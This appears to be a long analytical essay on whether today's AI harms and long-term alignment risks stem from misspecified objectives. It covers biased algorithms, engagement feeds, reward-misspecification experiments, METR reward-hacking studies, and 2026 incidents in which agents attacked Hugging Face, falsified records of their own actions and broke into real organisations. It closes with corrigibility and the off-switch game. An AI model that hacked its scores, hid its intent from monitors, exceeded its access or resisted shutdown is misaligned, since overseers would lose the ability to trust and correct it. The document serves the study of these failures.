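What people say they want is therefore also a proxy, and optimising it might show them more of the opinions they already hold. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility considerably without this effect. Both alternatives come from an exploratory analysis of a very small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter's ranking had chosen. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

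The feed clearly optimises an objective. Whether that objective is misspecified depends on what the site's owners want. If they want people to spend more time on the site, the objective matches their aim, and the fault lies in the aim. If they want to serve their users, the objective is misspecified, at least for politics. The ranking was opaque to outsiders, who needed a browser extension to see what it did, but Twitter could have asked its users the same questions at any time. A better objective would probably reduce some of the harm, though nothing in the audit suggests it would make people feel better about their opponents.

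### Alexander's doubts

In 2020 Scott Alexander reviewed Russell's book *Human Compatible* on his blog Slate Star Codex. He admired how normal the book makes superintelligence sound. He thought it did this by starting from harms that readers had already learned to fear from newspapers, then adding that future AI would be the same but worse. He was not sure that all those harms were real.

He made his case most sharply on algorithmic bias, writing that the popular examples mostly came down to the fact that no algorithm or human can satisfy several conflicting definitions of fairness at once. This is a good description of the famous dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica accused the program of racial discrimination. Loftus and colleagues explain in a 2018 paper in Stoyanovich and Wood's reader that ProPublica wanted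 people of different races with the same outcome to get the same predictions at equal rates. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same risk for each race. Mathematicians have shown that a score cannot meet both standards except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal rates of reoffending.

No impossibility theorem prevented improvement in the health algorithm, which Obermeyer and colleagues had written about the year before, and a new label removed most of its disparity. The case also bears on Alexander's other point, that nobody had shown algorithms to be more biased than people in general. Doctors made the final enrolment decisions after seeing the scores, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would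 have given 29.2%. The doctors therefore corrected very little of the bias, and a better algorithm would have corrected much more. This supports Alexander's comparison with humans but undermines his suggestion that the problem hardly deserved attention.

On radicalisation, he cited a study in which social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and others in which YouTube's recommendations did not push viewers to extremes. He had heard that older versions of the YouTube algorithm were worse. The later null results on Facebook and Instagram fit his view. The Twitter audit found that ranking can fill a feed with hostility whether or not it changes anyone's politics for long. He had not discussed this effect.

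His remaining doubts were about jobs and deepfakes, which are realistic forged videos and pictures. He asked why a forged video of a president should be more dangerous than a forged memo, and noted that people had so far used deepfakes for little worse than pornography. This is a fair answer to forecasts of nuclear war, but he gave little attention to the people whose faces appear in the pornography. He also thought the evidence showed that automation had not destroyed jobs. That evidence predates today's language models, so it cannot settle how they affect employment.

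Alexander's larger worry was that if people who warn about superintelligence also endorse every panic about present AI, the public may stop listening before the warning matters. He partly withdrew this because he saw little sign that the public punishes anyone for being wrong, but he still disliked the association. A commenter, Zack M. Davis, gave a simpler reason for care: readers can judge for themselves only if writers give the evidence that convinced the writers themselves. Russell's case for the control problem does not depend on deepfakes, so listing them does not strengthen it.

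### Where other harms fail the test

Research that Obermeyer and colleagues cite found that face recognition systems, which police increasingly use, do worse on women and Black people. In a 2020 comment in Nature, also in Stoyanovich and Wood's reader, Kusner and Loftus say that software which struggles to detect Black faces probably learned from data that mostly represented white people. Suppose that 5% of the training photographs show Black people, and that the system gets 20% of those wrong and 1% of the others. Its average error is

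0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%,

which looks excellent. Training to lower the average gives the system little reason to improve on the smaller group.

One could call average error a misspecified objective and give each group equal weight instead. That might help, but reweighting cannot add variety to a small set of photographs, and collecting more would help even without reweighting. The case therefore fits the description only in part. Opacity also played little role, since anyone can find the gap by measuring errors for each group separately. And when police use the system to watch people, those people may not benefit if it recognises them more accurately. Kusner and Loftus similarly argue that a more accurate predictive policing model would leave many of the ethical objections unresolved.

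State surveillance and most job losses fail the second question of the test because the government or employer gets what it wanted. The same is true of most of the harms on Acemoglu's list. Giving a system that tracks a minority group a more exact objective would make the harm worse.

Deepfakes are slightly harder to classify. The person who makes a forgery gets what he asked for, so it is misuse. But the developers of a general image generator may not have wanted anyone to forge pornography with it. If they count as the responsible people, their objective left something out. They could train the generator to refuse such requests, but this helps only with systems that developers still control, and a forger can use one whose developers don't care.

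### Crashes, contests and cancer

Self-driving cars seem to fit the framing better, because a learning system does something its makers clearly did not want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) uses these cars to question the list of accidents that Amodei and colleagues illustrated with a cleaning robot. Raji and Dobbe took three problems from the list, found real deployments that matched each one, and asked what had gone wrong.

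They chose two fatal crashes to illustrate safe exploration, the problem of learning without doing damage. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check recordings of operators but rarely did, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In Florida in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, and did not warn the driver or brake. The board's findings in that case included the driver's overreliance on automation and Tesla's poor method of checking that he was paying attention.

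The cars could not yet detect their surroundings well enough, and Raji and Dobbe point out that everyone expected such failures from products that were effectively being tested in public. Nothing in the findings suggests that either company had given its software the wrong objective, and no one had to discover a hidden fault. The crashes are still failures of control in the broad sense, because people who could have corrected the machine did not. They resemble the complacent supervision that Zerilli and colleagues describe much more than they resemble the feed.

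Raji and Dobbe use the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, as their example of side effects. A lawsuit accused Netflix of exposing subscribers' private records. People had decided to release the data, so subscribers could lose their privacy without any algorithm malfunctioning. Raji and Dobbe argue that those who control a system sometimes knowingly choose objectives that harm people with less power, and that a company may change course only if the law forces it to. They also include harms from building AI, such as poorly paid work labeling disturbing images and the energy used for training.

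Raji and Dobbe's third case fits the framing best. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a cancer adviser built with IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept patient records from the developers, so they used medical guidelines and journal articles instead. The advice was often too general to help. Raji and Dobbe also describe a new drug that regulators approved based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors' guidelines changed at once, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. (They present the project's closure as a result of this, but they date the drug to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the closure.) A proxy did stand in for what people wanted here, though the obvious remedy was better data or a different use for the software.

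Raji and Dobbe conclude that AI safety concentrates too much on the developer's control over rewards and training, when real failures come from networks of people and institutions. Others still use their argument, sometimes in a stronger form. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) cites them for the view that accidents in general are by-products of basic design choices and not unexpected behaviour. Raji and Dobbe draw that contrast about the harms of producing AI. It would not fit the health algorithm, because the choice of label was a basic design decision and its effect on Black patients still surprised the manufacturer.

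One reply is to widen the idea of a wrong objective, as *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) had already done. It counts an AI as misaligned whenever its reward differs from the true welfare of "relevant humans", and treats bias as an alignment problem. If Netflix's subscribers are relevant, then an objective that ignored their privacy was wrong even if it suited Netflix. This definition covers much of what Raji and Dobbe say the field leaves out. But it also covers state surveillance, since the people being watched are surely relevant, so it no longer distinguishes a system that fails to do what its operator wants from one that does what an operator with bad aims wants.

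A later version of safety researchers' list of problems, which Dan Hendrycks summarises in *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk*, adds "external safety", meaning the use of machine learning to reduce risks in how people handle AI systems. Its examples are cyberwarfare and global turbulence, which are very different problems from managers not checking on their drivers.

A failure can have several causes. Better supervision might have saved the woman in Tempe, and so might software that recognised her. An investigator who blames the company's culture has not shown that the software was irrelevant. Raji and Dobbe chose their cases to match categories, so the cases don't show how often institutions matter more than objectives. They do show that fixing the objective would not be enough. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes a similar position, calling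 alignment an important form of risk control but not a complete solution.

The premise that important present harms arise from wrong objectives therefore holds, but with fewer examples than its defenders often give. The health algorithm is a strong example and the feed is a partial one. In all these cases, secrecy, inattention or a missing measurement explains the late discovery better than the difficulty of interpreting a learned system does, so present harms give little support to the framing's claim about opacity.

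| Case | Objective optimised? | Different from what the responsible people wanted? | Opacity delayed discovery? | Better objective would have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-cost algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes, through secrecy | Mostly |
| Engagement feeds | Yes | Yes for political posts, if the aim is to serve users | Partly, through secrecy | Partly |
| Face recognition errors | Yes | Partly | Little | Partly, with better data |
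| Watson cancer adviser | Probably | Yes, through proxy data | No sign of it | Only with better data |
| Uber crash | Probably | No sign of it | No | No sign of it |
| Deepfakes | Yes | Not for the forger, perhaps for the developer | No | Only if developers keep control |
| State surveillance | Usually | No | No | No |
| Job loss | Usually | No | No | No |

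## Whether the failure persists as systems become more capable

The health algorithm that ranked patients by cost did harm even though it was not very capable. The argument that such cases and the dangers people fear from stronger systems are one problem relies on its fourth premise, that the same failure persists as systems become more capable. This could mean only that stronger systems still fail. It could also mean that they fail more often, or that each failure does more damage. Failures can become more frequent while each does less damage, or the reverse.

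### Stronger agents with the same wrong reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different capability on the same rewards, which differed from the true objective. They wrote nine such rewards for simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19 and insulin treatment for diabetes, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They made agents more capable mainly by enlarging their networks. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

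In one traffic simulation, an agent drove a car that had to join a busy motorway. The true objective was mainly short journeys, but the agent's reward was the average speed of the cars. Agents with small networks joined the motorway and slowed the other drivers a little. Agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road and never joined. Stopping can give a higher average speed than joining, even though the car's passengers never arrive. For example, if nine cars drive at 100 km/h while the tenth stands still, the average is 90 km/h. If the tenth car joins and all ten slow to 85 km/h, the average is lower.

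| Simulation | What was wrong with the reward | Did larger networks lower the true reward? | Was the drop abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the junction | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No | – |
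| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Diabetes | Medical risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning. In most cases the wrong reward and the true one were still positively correlated, so checking for a correlation would not have revealed the fault either.

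Greater capability helps when the wrong reward and the true objective call for the same skill. One Riverraid agent was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, while the true objective was the game's ordinary score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and so scored more points. In another case, where the reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did not reduce performance on the true objective, but longer training did after an initial improvement.

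The diabetes case is debatable. Larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the patient's medical risk, but Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the true objective they chose was to keep costs down for a poorer patient. A patient with good insurance might call it an improvement.

The experimenters wrote the rewards themselves, so five out of nine can't be used as an estimate of how often real objectives go wrong. The experiments do show that a fault in an objective can be harmless in a weak system but serious in a stronger one with the same objective.

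### Models that can describe what people want

The motorway agent had no general knowledge of roads or of why people travel, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives strong evidence that the failure will not disappear once systems understand what people mean. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave them programming and AI research tasks and scored the results automatically. When it asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a calculation, o3 wrote code that looked up the answer the scorer had already worked out and interfered with the scorer's timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

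Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. On one task, METR ran the model 20 times with each of several instructions and counted how often its first response described a plan to hack the score. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results.

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
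| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, differences of this size could be due to chance. METR also paid people to do its tasks, offering more for better scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the tasks. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, where the model could read the whole scoring program, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually did it in every run. A comparison between models therefore means little unless they face the same tasks in the same conditions.

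Later models have continued to hack rewards. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this behaviour, found explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack rewards in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. He also cites a study by the research group Transluce, which found that in nearly 2% of the real coding sessions it examined, agents lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work in flagrant or highly consequential ways.

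This is less obviously the same failure as the motorway agent's. That agent received exactly the reward it was trained on, whereas o3 received no reward from METR's scores. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and kept doing so on similar tests. If so, a misspecified training objective produced a learned goal, or at least a stable habit, that later led o3 to act against clear instructions.

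An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, summarised by Rogero, offers evidence about what that goal might be. The researchers trained o3 on claims about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program rewarded, then created conflicts between them. The model strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, increasingly so as training progressed. Turner had argued that reward shapes a system without necessarily becoming its aim, but he left open the case of language models that later undergo reinforcement learning. This model, at least, seems to have developed something close to reward-seeking.

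Current models also show the simpler fault, in which training produces a quirk that nobody wanted. OpenAI built a reward model to give its chatbot a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher when they mentioned creatures such as goblins. The chatbot learned to mention them, OpenAI used its answers to train later models, and several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins excessively.

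### A capability score that depends on cheating

Testing the fourth premise requires measuring both capability and failure, and reward hacking can make the capability measure unreliable. METR's main capability measure is the 50% time horizon. It estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, it does not measure how long the model itself can keep running. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in minutes, and would fail at such tasks half the time.

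METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. The evaluation's result depended on how METR treated the runs in which it detected cheating.

| How METR counts a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
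| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Excluding the runs with cheating isn't neutral, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting those runs as failures may understate what the model could do honestly, and counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. METR considers none of the figures robust.

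This matters if people use such scores to decide when a system needs stronger safeguards. With a score of 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol looks roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, while a score of 270 hours would put it far ahead of anything METR's tasks can measure. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but had to rely on long-term trends and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. A benchmark score is a proxy, and when a model hacks it, people have weaker evidence for deciding how closely to watch that model.

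### When reward hacking spreads

Cheating on a programming test does little harm unless it leads to misbehavior elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on whether it does, using the kind of reinforcement learning used to produce commercial models. According to Rogero's summary, a model that learned to hack its rewards also became drastically more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. A flawed objective for programming tasks had changed the model's behavior outside those tasks.

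Further training on human ratings removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. This is worrying because anyone who checked the model only by chatting with it would have thought the training had fixed it.

A stranger remedy, "inoculation prompting", worked better. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still hack, but because its instructions allow this, training does not reward it for defying them. Researchers don't understand well why this works. Later work has found gaps in the method, and MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it only as one defence among several.

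METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a second, monitoring model catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. OpenAI had found that a model trained with a monitor on its written reasoning could learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating. METR suggests using the monitor to find the loophole and then fixing the scoring program so that the cheat no longer earns reward. This takes more work and leaves undiscovered loopholes in place.

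### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on hacking exercises when some of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that, by mistake, were impossible, so they looked for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway.

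The investigators judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents could already produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and they wanted to know how to fool that check. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

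This fits the first half of the framing well. OpenAI wanted to learn how good its models were at the exercises, but the agents pursued a passing score, even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Without the impossible exercises, many agents would have had no reason to cheat, but they would probably still have been willing to. "Raise my own score" doesn't quite describe their goal, though, because some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others.

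The incident also bears on opacity. The agents studied ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models had already been exploiting an internal system for more than two months of training before a crash revealed it. OpenAI repaired the faults and carried on training. As with the harms of simpler systems, lack of attention explains much of the delay, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. (The investigators themselves relied heavily on AI agents, often unreliable ones, to read the huge volume of material.)

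Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of data. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercises. In July, Anthropic called this closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the fault lay mostly in the test set-up.

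A wrong description of the world and a wrong objective can lead to the same act. Suppose that finding the data is worth 1, that breaking into a real company costs 100, and that p is the probability that the target is real. An attack is worthwhile only if

1 − 100p > 0,

which requires p to be below 1%. A false statement that there is no internet access lowers p. An objective that ignores harm to outsiders removes the 100, and then the attack is worthwhile whatever p is. To tell these faults apart, one can look at what a model does once it has good evidence that the target is real.

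The three models differed in how they handled the possibility that their targets were real. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, so its error was mostly about the facts. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and never stopped for that reason, although in two runs it argued that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would not be acceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. That error is hard to treat as innocent because it permitted what the task rewarded.

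Anthropic's July explanation therefore fits the research model best and Opus 4.7 worst. Anthropic has since published a longer assessment, which noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes as contradicting the earlier explanation. The assessment adds a fourth incident, from January, that nobody found until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. Correct instructions would probably have prevented some of the break-ins, but a wrong description of the environment doesn't explain them all.

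### Falling rates and successful repairs

In a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, Rogero nonetheless calls the evidence mixed on whether more capable models hack rewards more often. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The ImpossibleBench benchmark gave the same general result, except among Claude models. SpecBench, which tests coding agents on long tasks, found less hacking overall in more capable models.

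Some of this improvement may depend on how hard the tests are. On another benchmark that Rogero cites, models that don't cheat on standard tasks may start cheating again on harder versions. If models cheat mainly when they are stuck, they will cheat less on a fixed set of tasks as they improve, because fewer of the tasks leave them stuck. The rate of cheating in ordinary use would fall only if people didn't give better models harder work.

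METR gives another reason to distrust a fall in failure rates. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because the cheating suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. This is reasonable, but the premise can become impossible to refute if rising rates count in its favour and falling rates are attributed to concealment. Evidence against the premise would have to come from tests that don't rely on visible cheating, such as better versions of the audits for hidden objectives.

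The most direct evidence that people can repair these failures comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They set teams of AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, to work on ten known failures one at a time, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. Each agent proposed a way to train a small open model, trained it for about half an hour, saw its scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

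share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that went from 40% to 70% honest answers would score one half. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. Because this mean multiplies the scores together, a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall, which makes it harder to win by exploiting the quirks of one test. Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned on a single benchmark did not carry over to others, as one would expect if each benchmark is only a proxy.

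Methods tuned on several benchmarks did carry over. For all ten failures, the best method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and it worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations with an automated tester, the improvement held for almost every failure. A separate trial used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 against all ten failures together. After about 60 hours it scored 65% on the tester's measure, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. (The agent had been optimising the same kind of measure, so this trial is a weaker test of real improvement.)

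These results are evidence against any claim that the failures are hard to repair, but they apply only to failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, where models learn much of their reward hacking. The failure reappeared in the automated researchers doing the repairs, which cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a lucky score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating.

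### Rarer failures that cost more

A falling rate of failure does not by itself mean less harm. If a company runs N tasks, a fraction q of them go wrong and each failure costs c on average, then

expected harm = N × q × c.

Suppose a better model cuts the failure rate per task, q, from 1% to 0.1%, but people trust it with work where a failure does 100 times as much harm. The expected harm per task is then ten times higher, and the total rises further if people also give the model more tasks.

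The 2026 incidents were failures of this rare and damaging kind. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them, about 1 in 23,500, were involved in the incidents. That is a far lower rate than o3's 0.7%, though the two figures count different things. When o3 cheated, METR got a worthless program and a false score. In Anthropic's six runs, models took passwords, entered a database of real records and released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, which a weaker model with the same disposition could not have done.

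In 2025 METR called the cheating it had seen relatively benign. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but a rate can't be calculated without the number of runs.

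The evidence therefore supports a limited form of the fourth premise. Frontier models still pursue scores at the expense of what people want, and their failures can now do more damage, but nobody has shown that models fail more often as they improve. Some of the extra damage comes from how people choose to use the models. Anthropic ran its exercises without the safeguards it puts on released models, and says those safeguards would have blocked the break-ins. The models also could not have reached a real company if they had run on machines with no outside connection.

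## What changes when a system can resist correction

Once people knew what was wrong with the health algorithm and the other failed systems described so far, they could correct them. If a fault does h units of harm a day and people remove it after T days, the total harm is hT. Secrecy and inattention can make T long, but the health algorithm did nothing to lengthen it.

The best reason to think long-term safety is a different kind of problem is that T could come to depend on the system. A machine able and disposed to prevent its own correction could delay it indefinitely. People can keep revising an objective, or retrain a model on a known failure, only if the system doesn't stop them. A jammed autopilot is also hard to correct, but it won't resist the crew's repeated attempts to repair it. Alexander's phrase "an entirely new class of actor" is persuasive mainly because of this difference.

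### Why a machine might resist

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and their goals, even if nobody programs them to, unless their makers explicitly counteract this tendency. The example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) is a robot built to play chess. If somebody turns it off, it plays no more chess. Being turned off is therefore very bad by the robot's own measure, and it will try to prevent it. It has a similar reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would play less chess. Self-protection is an instrumental goal here, meaning that the robot pursues it only because it helps the robot play chess.

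Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, named the property such a robot lacks. A corrigible system at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not deceive or manipulate them, it tends to repair broken safety measures or report the damage, and it preserves their ability to correct it even as it changes itself or builds other systems. Soares and colleagues point out that a machine can understand its makers perfectly and still be incorrigible. If it maximises an objective U and learns that they meant to give it a different one, U*, switching to U* still scores badly under U.

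An obvious fix is to reward the machine for shutting down when somebody presses a button, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose that finishing its work is worth 10 points to the machine, that there is an even chance of somebody pressing the button, and that the machine loses 1 point if it prevents or causes the press. If shutting down is worth 4, leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average and preventing the press is worth 9. If shutting down is worth 16, leaving the button alone is worth 13 on average and causing the press is worth 15. Soares and colleagues warn that a machine in the second case might do something harmful just to make its programmers press the button. The machine has no reason to interfere only when shutting down is also worth about 10.

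*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this last approach indifference and lists two others. Developers can build a system that acts as if nobody will ever shut it down, or one that is uncertain about its own reward, which is Russell's remedy. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead defends building a machine whose goal is its own shutdown. If such a machine found a way to escape control, it would use that to turn itself off, which would also warn people of what it could do. The paper argues that the danger of manipulation, which Soares and colleagues raised, is not so serious.

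### Four further premises

The chess robot's reason to resist is not enough to cause a loss of control. The long-term worry also depends on four assumptions: systems will plan over long periods, most of their possible goals will give them instrumental reasons to avoid being changed, they will be capable enough to act on those reasons, and the harm will be irreversible. People have raised serious objections to each assumption.

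Planning matters because resistance usually costs something now and pays off later. If resisting costs c and secures one unit of reward at every later step, it is worthwhile only if

c < γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the weight on later rewards. With γ at 0.5 the right-hand side is 1, and with γ at 0.99 it is 99. A system that cares only about its present task has little to gain by surviving the task. Developers may therefore be able to avoid the problem by not building systems with longer aims.

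Philosophers have criticized the premise about instrumental reasons more than any other. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, observes that an agent may have many final goals, and that some of them, such as respect for what people want, may count against staying switched on. The argument also has to cover situations in which the agent's actions would lead to a catastrophe, which would frustrate many goals. These points are a good reply to the claim that nearly any goal would make a machine dangerous, but a weaker reply to the worry that developers might carelessly produce a machine with few goals and no concern for people.

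Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the premise about motives. He finds some truth in the idea that power would be useful to an agent with randomly chosen goals. But without knowing an agent's goals, we often cannot tell which of its options gives it more power, so the result predicts little about what the agent will do. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The premise about motives is therefore most useful where the premise about capability already holds.

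Early critics of Omohundro doubted that a capable system would use its capability against people, because cooperation and trade are also useful for most goals. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) tested this with a mathematical model in which an agent gathers resources from separate regions of a universe and spends them to bring about states it values. The agent trades as long as trade brings in more than force or other means. In this model, the critics are right as long as people, with help from any machines on their side, can ensure that the agent gains less by force than by trade. The model cannot predict whether any system will become strong enough to change that.

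People already suffer harm that nobody can undo, such as the death of the woman hit by Uber's test car in Tempe. The new harm would be a permanent loss of the power to correct the system. But a system could avoid shutdown without taking that power from anyone, since it might keep running simply by being too useful to turn off. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds this gap in a well-known theorem by Turner and colleagues, which shows that under certain conditions the best policies tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such policies would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Even then, the agents would disempower humanity only if they regarded doing so as necessary to prevent their shutdown.

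None of these objections shows that such a system is impossible, and a single advanced system that satisfies the four premises might be enough to justify the worry. But the objections show that the danger depends on what people build and how much power they give it.

### The off-switch game

Russell's machine is uncertain about what people want and treats what they do as evidence. This design is meant to remove its motive to resist correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) analyzes what such a machine would do about its off switch.

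Suppose a household robot is about to throw away a box of old papers. It thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the papers are rubbish, in which case throwing them away is worth +10 to the owner. There is a 0.1 chance that they are family letters, in which case it is worth −20. The robot can act at once and bypass the switch, announce its plan and wait, or turn itself off, which is worth 0. If the owner always stops it when she should and never otherwise, then

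acting at once = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

waiting = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The robot does better by waiting because the owner has information that it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot leaves the switch alone, without any drive to obey or special reward for shutting down, because its objective is to satisfy the owner's preferences and her decision is evidence about them.

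The press has to carry information for this to work. If a faulty switch turned the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 3.5, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. People fall somewhere between the faulty switch and the perfect owner. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever is in the box, then

waiting = 0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.1 × e × (−20) = 9 − 11e.

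This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. Sometimes a machine should ignore the person at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch.

The robot's willingness to wait also depends on how sure it is.

| Robot's probability that the papers are rubbish | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect owner | Owner's error rate above which the robot will not wait |
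|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of what its owner wants cannot learn anything from the owner, so it gains nothing by waiting, and any chance that the owner will make an error makes waiting worse than deciding for itself. A machine with a fixed, known objective, as in Russell's standard model, is in this position. A robot that begins uncertain may also end up in the bottom row as it learns about its owner, which is harmless if it has learned correctly.

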